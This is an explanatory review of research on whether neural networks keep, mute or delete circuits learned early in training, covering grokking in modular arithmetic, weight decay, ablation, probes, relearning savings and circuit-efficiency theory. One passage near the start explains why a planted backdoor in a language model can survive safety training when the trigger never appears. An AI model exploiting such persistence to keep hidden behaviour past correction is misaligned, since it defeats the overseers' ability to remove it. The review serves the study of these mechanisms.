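# Do neural networks keep or discard the circuits they learn first?

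## What is an early-learned circuit, and what would it mean for one to survive?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets. Networks often learn two methods for the same task during training. At first they get the right answers crudely, by memorizing individual training examples or by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. Later they may learn a method that also works on examples outside the training data. The first method is still in the weights when the second one forms, and it is not obvious what happens to it next.

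Ordinary training can change every weight at every step, so later steps can overwrite the old method, but they need not do so once it has stopped doing harm. Does training all the weights together erase traces of earlier stages, or do those traces accumulate in the finished network, as biologists say they do in evolved bodies?

### How training changes the weights

The units of a network are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's output is the network's answer. The loss is a single number measuring how far the answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. A weight's gradient is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little and everything else stayed the same. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the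 direction that lowers the loss, and the size of the step is the gradient times a constant called the learning rate. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step.

Joint optimization is training in which every parameter can change at every step to reduce one loss. Old components can therefore change too, whereas freezing their weights and training only the rest would protect them.

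Many training runs add weight decay, a pressure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives the update for plain gradient descent, which for a single weight w comes to

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − η · g

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay and g the gradient for that weight. With η at 0.001 and λ at 1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.999. A weight that gets no other push falls to about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000. A weight that the loss depends on does not vanish like this, because the gradient pushes back as soon as the shrinking does damage, and the weight settles where the two pressures balance.

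(The name covers two procedures, which matters when one compares experiments. In plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights has the same effect as adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) points out that the equivalence fails for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight. Under Adam the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than true decay would. Two studies that both report "weight decay" may therefore have put different pressure on an old circuit.)

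Weight decay matters here because gradient descent can leave the weights of an unused circuit unchanged. Suppose a later part of the network multiplies the output of some old unit by zero. Changing the weights that feed the unit then cannot change the loss, so their gradient is zero and only decay still acts on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, offers a similar explanation for why a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger in the input, can survive safety training in a language model. If the training never includes the trigger, it probably supplies little gradient against the mechanism behind the backdoor.

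### A table of sums and a rule for sums

Take a small network that receives two digits from 0 to 9 and should return their sum. There are 100 ordered pairs. Train it on 60 and hold back the other 40. Early on, the network can fit the training pairs by building what amounts to a lookup table, with one internal pattern for "3 and 4" that leads to 7, another for "8 and 5" that leads to 13, and so on. That is a memorizing solution, a way of fitting the training examples one by one that fails on new examples. The network gets its 60 pairs right and does badly on the 40. With further training it may come to compute the sum from the two digits, which is a general solution: it follows the rule behind the data and so gets all 100. (Researchers speak of grokking when accuracy on the held-back examples jumps long after accuracy on the training examples is near perfect.)

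A crude first solution can also be a shortcut instead of a table. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If the second digit had been 3 in every training pair, "add three to the first digit" would have fitted them all. The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The usual examples involve photographs. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes image classifiers that may rely on the background or texture instead of the object. A shortcut does better than a table on new examples, as long as the feature still predicts the label in them.

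A circuit is a set of a network's weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation, here the lookup or the addition. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a part of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote very small transformers (the transformer is the design behind today's language models) as sums of separate paths from input to output, each of which can be read by itself. A subnetwork is a cruder notion. It is a subset of the weights that performs some function alone, and it is found by setting the other weights to zero.

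Researchers have to propose a circuit and then check it, and Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A claim that the table has gone can be no more reliable than the earlier claim to have located it. The table and the rule may also share units, in which case there is no clear boundary between them.

### What can happen to the table

Training may delete an early-learned circuit. If it does, the weights that stored the circuit's entries shrink to zero or are reused for other computations, and no procedure could recover the entries.

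The table could also become a muted circuit. The network still looks up "3 and 4" and produces a 7 internally, but another part cancels that output before it reaches the answer. In a transformer, the obvious place for this is the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer writes there persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and writing out its negative, though some of them may do so only in certain situations.

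Both solutions can also stay in use. The network then adds the table's contribution to the rule's, and the two agree on training pairs.

The circuit that implements the rule may reuse some or all of the lookup table. A lookup needs some internal code for each digit, and a circuit that adds could take over that code while the lookup itself disappears. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports a candidate for this kind of reuse in a pretrained language model. It pruned checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from early in training, before the model generalized, and found the same nine attention heads as in subnetworks of the trained model. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Most of the nine did something simple. For example, in a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, four of them attended to words that occur in both sentences. The overlap shows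 that early components persisted, but showing that the later solution depends on them takes an intervention.

Finally, the network may keep only a latent trace of the circuit. The remaining fragments are too incomplete to produce an answer even when nothing suppresses them, but they are enough for a measurement to detect or to make relearning faster.

A circuit can fall under two of these headings at once. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on tasks that included counting the letter a in a string. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further, on a narrower dataset) to count the letter b. In the new data the number of b's was often exactly one more than the number of a's, so the model could keep counting a's and add one. They call such a small added transformation a wrapper. The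 old circuit looks muted because the model no longer outputs its count, but it is still in use because the model computes the new answer from that count.

### Why correct answers cannot settle it

Suppose the network now gets all 100 sums right. The table and the rule agree on the 60 training pairs, so we can't tell from the output whether the table, the rule, or both produced it. The table has no entries for the other 40, so those answers don't show whether it survives. A perfect score is therefore compatible with every fate above. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

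Behaviour can show which solution a network is using when the two solutions give different answers. A classifier that relies on backgrounds should misclassify a cow on a beach, and a memorised lookup table should repeat the wrong answer from a misprinted training pair. Such inputs can reveal an old solution that is still in use, but not whether an unused circuit has been deleted or only suppressed, since it has no effect on the answer in either case.

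### Tests that look inside

Going further requires intervening on the network, reading its internal activity or training it again. For the sums network, the control is a network that learned the rule from a different 60 pairs and so never contained this table. The outcomes should look roughly like this.

| Fate of the table | Switch off the rule | Switch off the table | Read internal activity for table entries | Retrain on the 60 pairs with the rule off |
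|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | All pairs fail | Nothing left to switch off | No better than the control | No faster than the control |
| Muted | All pairs fail, until the suppressing part goes too | No change | Entries readable | Much faster |
| In use beside the rule | The 60 training pairs stay right | Weaker answers on the 60 pairs | Entries readable | Little to relearn |
| Reused inside the rule | All pairs fail | The rule fails too | The reused part readable | Depends on what else is left |
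| Latent trace | All pairs fail | No change | Fragments, perhaps | Somewhat faster |

Ablation switches off part of a network by replacing its output with zero or an average value. The experimenter then measures the damage. If the behaviour degrades, the part was necessary. An ablation that changes nothing is weaker evidence that the part was unnecessary, because a redundant pathway may have taken over.

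Repeating the same ablation at many checkpoints shows more than doing it once at the end of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) did this for a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They studied neurons that respond mostly to one category of image. In the early and middle parts of the network, this selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the data), then fell over the next three to five, though not to zero. Removing the most selective neurons hurt accuracy more in the early epochs than later, clearly in two of the three parts they examined and less clearly in the third. Removing random neurons hurt about equally throughout. They conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestiges of a crude early strategy. That is plausible, but removing random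 neurons did more damage at every epoch, so accuracy did not depend mostly on the selective neurons even at their peak. The results are also averages over whole parts of the network, so they cannot show that the selective neurons left at the end are the same ones that mattered at the start.

Pruning can be used to search for the parts of a network whose removal isolates a given function or restores it. In the letter-counting model, Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would restore the count of a's, and removing just 5 to 15 was enough when fine-tuning had used a small learning rate. A search that can delete any number of neurons might create a capability that was not there before, but it is hard to see how deleting so few would build a counter from nothing. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can suppress a capability without erasing it. However, fine-tuning switches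 the data halfway through and uses a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than pretraining, so it is gentler than one long run of joint optimization.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity to predict some property. If it succeeds, the information is there, and in the letter-counting model a probe could usually still read off the number of a's. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may pick up "leftover" information that the network never uses. That is usually a nuisance, but here the goal is to find those leftovers. They also warn that a powerful enough probe can do the computation itself, which is a problem here too. The standard check is to compare the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy when trained on random ones.

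During training, a network's representation of a feature can rotate, so that an old feature looks new, and the components that run an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Comparing weights directly between checkpoints would make both changes look like deletions. It is safer to determine what a component does at each checkpoint.

Relearning speed is the oldest of these tests. Psychologists call the effect savings, which *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines as faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting. The result depends on what relearning is compared against, and this differs between studies. Jain and colleagues made an unusually clean comparison using models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, and afterwards 12% of its stories still had one, the same share as for a control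 model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Training both models to write twists then revealed the difference in their histories. After 30 steps the first model was at 56% and the control at 31%; after 300 steps it was 69% against 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81% against 75%.

Savings can be much smaller. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model first learned German and then switched to another language, like a child adopted abroad. It relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models without that early exposure, and in 12.8% fewer than controls that had started on a third language. Replacing the earliest layers reduced the advantage most, which suggests that the remnant was there. A saving of that size looks more like a latent trace than an intact circuit that had been switched off, though savings on different tasks are hard to compare.

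Deletion is the hardest outcome to prove, because a negative result on any of these tests shows only that the test did not find the old solution. The result can also depend on when the test is run. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) identifies settings in which a model loses old facts while learning new ones, then recovers them as the same fine-tuning continues, without seeing any old examples. Learning the new facts shifts the model's internal activity in a shared direction, and the old answers return when that shift shrinks. A researcher who tested the model at the low point, and only by asking it questions, would have recorded the facts as gone.

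## How does a network get rid of a memorized solution?

The best-studied case of a network dropping a memorized solution is grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training before the jump.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the general solution one such network had learned, then tracked when that solution appeared during training and when the memorized one faded.

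### The algorithm that replaces the table

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must return their sum, less 113 if the sum is 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, the version of Adam with true weight decay, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

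The trained network turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a by the angle wa, which it stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Its middle part then combines the two inputs through the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer always gets the top score.

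One frequency would be enough on paper, but the margin would be tiny. Take 50 + 80 = 130, for which the right answer is 17. With k = 14, the answer 17 scores 1 and the answer 25 scores 0.998, because being off by 8 rotates the angle by 112/113 of a turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the answer 25, the other four cosines are about −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so the total is 1.40, against 5 for the answer 17. The answer 18, which is off by one, gets −1.97. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. (The real network gives the waves unequal weights, which doesn't move the shared peak.)

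Several checks support this description. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so whatever else the finished network still computed was slightly hurting its performance.

### When the table goes

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure the two solutions separately at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is computed from only the five-frequency part of the scores, so it falls as the general circuit forms. Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with that part deleted. A memorized lookup table should be spread over all frequencies, so deleting five should hardly affect it. If excluded loss is high, the network can no longer answer the training pairs without the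 general circuit.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network built the general circuit while its test loss stayed flat, and test accuracy jumped only after the circuit had formed. Until the jump, the memorized table's contribution presumably outweighed the circuit's on unseen pairs. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the remaining weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the jump marks the removal of the memorizing components. In their account, the general circuit needs smaller weights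 to fit the same training pairs, so weight decay can gradually remove the table without raising the training loss.

Circuit formation and cleanup are less separate than their names suggest. Excluded loss rises during circuit formation and is level during cleanup, so the memorized solution was already getting worse at fitting the training pairs well before test accuracy jumped. The measures also can't be computed until training ends, because the five frequencies come from the finished network.

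Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, checked the order of events in 29 similar transformers trained on addition modulo 97. All of them memorized their training pairs within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. On average, restricted loss had completed half its fall about 1,970 steps before that point, and excluded loss had completed half its rise about 1,030 steps before it. The general circuit therefore formed first. However, test accuracy was already climbing while the memorized solution was fading. It rose from 16% to 82% between 3,000 and 500 steps before the 95% mark, so calling this a "jump" is slightly misleading.

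Over the same stretch, excluded loss rose from 4.8 to 16.6, which means the scores left after deleting the waves strongly favored wrong answers for the training pairs. If the table had simply disappeared, the loss should have been about 4.6, the value for guessing evenly among 97 answers. Excluded loss can show that the memorizing part no longer works by itself, but it is a poor measure of how much of that part is left.

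Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many independent directions each weight matrix needs to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. The count fell from 27–53 per matrix before the transition to 8–13 after it, as one would expect if a few waves replaced a large table. In runs that memorized but never grokked, the count fell only slowly and stayed much higher. To test whether this compression causes grokking, they capped the rank of certain matrices from the start, which limits how many directions a matrix can use. The capped networks grokked no sooner than a control with the same construction but no cap, and tight caps often prevented grokking.

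### Other tasks, other circuits

The waves are a special case of a method that Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) described in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained networks to combine elements of a finite group (a set of operations that can follow one another), mainly the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the one that has the same effect as both in succession. It converts each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies that product by the matrix for the candidate's inverse and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the result. The trace is largest when the result is the identity matrix, which happens when the candidate is right. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

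These networks also grokked, but they learned the general solution in parts. In the main run, the network learned one family of matrices around epoch 250 and another around epoch 50,000. Networks trained with different random seeds learned different families in a different order. So not every network follows the three phases seen in the modular addition network.

The general solution also contains a lookup table. Chughtai and colleagues found that the network memorizes which matrix goes with each of the 120 reorderings, but no longer needs an entry for each of the 14,400 pairs. "Removing memorization" here means dropping the table of pairs while still storing facts about single reorderings.

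In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked at which units carry each solution. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 examples. Each input was a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. The network had to learn which three. Merrill and colleagues removed the units with the smallest incoming weights until a prediction changed. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large, dense subnetwork. Afterwards, six or eight units were enough to reproduce the network's predictions in all five runs.

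Those few units had been almost inactive during memorization and then grew rapidly. The units that had dominated during memorization grew slightly before the jump and then shrank towards zero. This is good evidence that the network replaced the first solution with one built from largely different units, rather than repurposing the old ones. However, this network had far more units than the task needs, so it had plenty of room to build the replacement from other units.

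The first solution was not always pure memorization, though. In a separate experiment on addition, accuracy on unseen pairs before the jump matched what a network would get by reversing the pair and looking it up, for instance answering 4 + 3 from a stored entry for 3 + 4. A crude solution can include part of the rule. (The training labels in all these tasks were also correct. With some wrong labels, a network would have a reason to keep memorizing.)

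### Does weight decay do the removing?

In 2023 the evidence strongly suggested that weight decay removes the memorized solution. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker decay made grokking take much longer, and that their networks never grokked without decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a pressure towards smaller or simpler solutions. Later work confirmed that the amount of decay matters, but found that too much can prevent grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with about 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs with no decay, in 90% with a decay strength of 0.1, and in none with a strength of 1. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, likewise found that only a narrow range of decay strengths worked. In some of their networks, strong decay apparently prevented memorization.

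Those experiments kept the decay constant throughout training, so they can't separate its effect on removing the table from its other effects. Changing the decay partway through training is more informative. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) waited until their transformers had memorized the training data for addition modulo 97, then switched the decay off in three runs and held the total size of the weights fixed in another three. None of these six runs grokked, while all three runs left unchanged did.

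They also derived a formula for the delay. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. After memorization V shrinks roughly exponentially, and the jump comes at about the time it reaches a threshold V*:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the value of V at memorization, η is the learning rate, λ is the decay strength, and κ is a measured correction for AdamW, about 0.25 in the main setting. With V_mem near 11,900, V* near 2,500, η at 0.001 and λ at 1, the delay is about 3,100 steps. Halving the decay strength doubles the delay. The formula was fitted on one setting and then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings with an average error of 17.7%, although the delays differed by a factor of up to 41.

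Shrinking the weights is not enough. When Truong and colleagues cut every weight by 10% at the moment of memorization in three further runs, the networks still grokked at roughly the usual time, though three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The weights also have to change relative to one another. If all the weights are treated as one long vector, that vector moved through an angle of about 47 degrees from its memorized state in the runs that grokked, but got stuck near 12 degrees in those that failed.

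Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, made many more interventions, each much smaller. They briefly raised or lowered the decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the jump came. They did this 239,260 times, branching off from 70 training runs on three tasks. Early in the plateau, the changes had no consistent effect. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, raising the decay made the jump come earlier and lowering it made the jump come later, with larger changes shifting it more.

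In their main task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau, so the change in how the network responded to decay didn't come from the whole network slowly shrinking. Some components may have shrunk while others grew, but the timing of the jump can't show which. In the runs of Truong and colleagues, the squared weights fell to about a fifth over the delay. The total size of the weights therefore doesn't reliably show what is happening to the table.

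Switching the decay off after grokking has a very different result. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had already grokked a balanced-brackets task lost only 0.009 in accuracy when training continued without decay, so the general solution persists without it. The paper also calls decay the engine of compression, "not the engine of generalization", but its experiment can't establish this because the network had already generalized before decay was switched off.

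A declining probe score under weight decay is weak evidence of deletion. In the same experiment, a linear probe explained 85% of the variation in bracket nesting depth while weight decay was on, and 99% with it off. The information had been there all along, in a form that the linear probe captured less well.

### Grokking without weight decay

The biggest revision since 2023 concerns why networks without weight decay so often fail to grok. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the failure to rounding errors. Such networks usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The loss on an example is then

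−ln(e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k))

where z_y is the score of the right answer and the sum runs over all answers k.

Once every training answer is right, the network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by multiplying all its scores by a growing factor. This widens the gaps between scores without changing the predictions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, an answer that scores more than about 16 points below the top one adds so little to the sum used to compute the loss that rounding can erase its contribution. When rounding erases the contributions of all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the right answer. Learning then stops, sometimes before the network has made any progress on unseen examples.

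Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. With this change, networks grokked common benchmark tasks, including modular addition, without any regularization, while their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalized without the long delay. On this account, weight decay works in the usual setup partly by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue.

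That makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which Truong and colleagues switched off weight decay. The weights then grew, which may have stalled learning and made the runs fail even if decay wasn't needed to remove the table. Stalled learning is a less likely explanation for the runs with a fixed weight size, although scores can still become too large even if the overall size of the weights doesn't grow.

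Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, say their results refute the claim that grokking depends on a cleanup phase driven by weight decay. They used distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the output probabilities of a trained teacher. The teacher had already grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With Prieto and colleagues' replacement for softmax, the student grokked without weight decay while its weights grew.

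The student's grokking without weight decay is evidence that decay isn't required, but learning from a teacher that has already found the general solution is a different problem. Without the teacher or weight decay, the student did not grok in 15,000 steps, even with the replacement for softmax. The argument against cleanup also relies on the total size of the weights, which can rise while a particular set of weights shrinks. Merrill and colleagues saw a few units grow rapidly while most of the others decayed.

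Mehendale and Chopra provide a simpler counterexample, with no teacher. They trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition, using squared error and no softmax. It reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and about 13,400 with a decay strength of 0.1. In the standard version, with weak decay, the network's outputs depended on about 122 of 128 directions in the first layer both before and after the jump in test accuracy, so it showed no sign of the narrowing that accompanied cleanup in the transformers. They attribute the high count to the squared-error loss, which makes the network reproduce every frequency in its targets. The high count is therefore not evidence that a memorized table survived.

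These results refute the claim that test accuracy can jump only if weight decay first removes the memorized solution. They don't undermine the evidence for cleanup in networks trained with decay. Suppose that on some unseen pair the table favours a wrong answer by 3 points and the general circuit favours the right one by 2, so the network gets the pair wrong. Weight decay can fix this by shrinking the table's 3 points to less than 2. Without decay, the general circuit can grow until it favours the right answer by 4, and the network gets the pair right with the table unchanged. A network that groks without decay might still contain its entire table. Researchers could check whether the table still works by deleting the general circuit and testing the network on its training pairs.

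## Does weight decay remove the old circuit completely?

A network can grok under weight decay and still keep part of its memorized table, as long as the general solution affects the output more than what remains of the table. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked out when the old circuit is completely gone at the lowest loss and when a small part of it remains.

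### Circuit efficiency

Larger scores keep lowering the loss even after every training answer is right, but they usually need larger weights, which decay works against. (Researchers call these scores logits.)

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. To compare circuits, Varma and colleagues scale each one until it produces the same average logit, then take its parameter norm P, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A lower P means a more efficient circuit. If two circuits both answer the training examples, training can keep the logits the same and reduce the weights by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

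Weight decay produces grokking if the general solution is more efficient than the memorized one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training could change only how strongly each table contributed. The general table gave the right answer on every example, while the memorizing table was right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the rest. When the general table was more efficient, with a norm of 1 against the memorizing table's 2, and learned slowly at first, the test loss fell after a delay. The general table's contribution began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. When they raised the general table's norm to 4, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough for grokking, but because the tables were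 hardcoded, it doesn't show that real networks meet them.

### How much of the table remains at the lowest loss

In Theorem D.4, Varma and colleagues derive how strong training should make each of several circuits. They assume that all the circuits produce the same logits on the training examples. A circuit's strength, s, is the number that multiplies its logits. (They call this the circuit's weight, which is easy to confuse with the network's own weights.) Strengthening a circuit means enlarging the network weights that make it up, and they assume that a circuit of strength s has norm s^(1/κ) · P, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ is a constant.

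The scaling exponent κ describes how quickly the output grows with the weights. In a plain network with κ layers and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. (This κ is unrelated to the correction factor in the formula for the grokking delay.) The quantity that training minimizes is then

training loss + (α/q) · Σ (s_i^(1/κ) · P_i)^q

where α is the strength of the decay and the norm exponent q is 2 for ordinary weight decay. The settings for the paper's simulation also list a q of 113, but that is the number of possible answers.

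Because the circuits give the same training logits, the training loss depends only on their total strength. Moving strength from one circuit to another changes only the decay term. The cheapest division depends on how κ compares with q:

- If κ is at least q, every circuit less efficient than the best one gets a strength of zero.
- If κ is less than q, each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−qκ/(q−κ)), so every circuit keeps some.

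The simulation used q = 2, κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2, which makes the exponent −2.4/0.8 = −3. The memorizing circuit therefore remains, at 2^(−3), or one eighth, the strength of the general circuit.

One can check this by comparing how much the weight decay penalty rises when each circuit gets slightly stronger. The increase is proportional to P² · s^(2/3), which is 1 for the general circuit at strength 1 and 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the memorizing circuit at strength 1/8. Because the two are equal, shifting a little strength from either circuit to the other doesn't reduce the penalty. As the memorizing circuit's strength approaches zero, the penalty for adding a little more also approaches zero, so the optimum never removes that circuit entirely.

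With κ = 2 the cost of extra strength is simply P², whatever the strength already is. Each unit costs 4 in the memorizing circuit and 1 in the general one. Moving strength to the general circuit always saves something, until the memorizing circuit has none left. For the same two norms, the outcome changes quickly between these cases:

| Scaling exponent κ | Memorizing circuit's strength relative to the general one |
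|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 |
| 1.8 | 1/262,144 |
| 2 or more | 0 |

A table one eighth as strong as the general circuit would cause no errors on unseen examples, because the general circuit would favour the right answer eight times as strongly as the table favoured a wrong one.

A plain network with two or more layers has a κ of at least 2, which puts it in the bottom row. I wouldn't conclude from this that weight decay completely removes the old circuit from the transformers in these experiments, though the theorem seems to imply it.

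 Their residual connections let signals skip layers, so different parts of the network scale differently and no single κ describes it.

The assumption of identical logits is also strong, because two circuits can both be right on every training pair and still give the wrong answers different logits. The five waves in Nanda and colleagues' network give some wrong answers fairly high logits. If a table entry pushes one of those logits down, it lowers the training loss in a way that the waves don't, and the theorem no longer implies that weight decay removes the entry.

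Finally, the theorem shows where the loss is lowest, but not that training gets there. When κ is above 2, a general circuit that is still very weak adds more to the weight decay penalty than it takes off the training loss. The memorizing circuit alone is then a local minimum, and the general circuit has to grow past a certain size before decay favours it.

### Changing the amount of data

Whether the general solution is more efficient than memorizing depends on the amount of training data. If the training set gains one more pair, a network that computes sums already gets it right without changing its weights, but a lookup table needs another entry, which takes extra weight. The norm needed to memorize therefore grows with the dataset, while the norm needed for a rule stays the same. With only a handful of examples, the lookup table should need a smaller norm. The critical dataset size is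 where the two solutions are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this by measuring the parameter norm that one-layer transformers needed to produce a given logit on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which no rule can fit, so these networks could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to learn the general rule, and checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the rule's sine and cosine waves. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, and the general ones did not. However, results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

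The theory also predicts that grokking can run backwards, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, reached 100% test accuracy, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The subset size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because decay strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. They found ungrokking on other arithmetic and group tasks too.

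Ungrokking shows that weight decay works against whichever circuit needs more weight for the same result, regardless of which formed first. In ordinary grokking that is the older circuit, but after the dataset shrinks it is the general solution.

Near the critical size, the theory allows either one circuit to take over or the network to settle on a mixture and get middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six clearly ended in this state, one with a test accuracy of 83%.

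Some mixtures were temporary. A network trained on 1,532 pairs reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had developed a more efficient version of the general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. Even when a mixture looks stable, the general circuit may therefore be slowly replacing the old one.

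Still, the general circuit's share seems to change gradually. In networks that started from the general solution, the ratio of its logit to the memorized one rose smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. That looks more like the theorem's split between the circuits than one circuit completely replacing the other. The measurement is indirect, though. Varma and colleagues counted whatever the waves didn't explain as memorization, and they warn that this tends to underestimate the table's contribution. In one ordinary grokking run, that measured contribution fell to about zero by epoch 4,000, but the same bias makes this weak evidence of complete removal.

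The order of training also affected the results. Networks that started from the general solution kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 training pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because initialization and training history affect which circuits a network finds.

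### How long removal takes

Even if the lowest loss has no room for the old circuit, removing it takes time. A rough estimate is easy for a circuit that no longer affects the answer, because only decay acts on its weights. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, they halve in about

ln 2 / (ηλ) steps.

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, the values Varma and colleagues used, weight decay alone halves a weight in 693 steps. With 0.0003 and 0.1, halving takes about 23,100 steps. Shrinking a weight to about a thousandth of its original size takes ten halvings, or 6,930 steps in the first setting and 231,000 in the second.

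The old circuit's output can shrink faster than its weights. If the circuit has two layers and the weights in both shrink to a tenth of their size, its output shrinks to about a hundredth. The circuit then has almost no influence, but its weights keep the same pattern at a smaller scale, and a search for latent traces might find that pattern.

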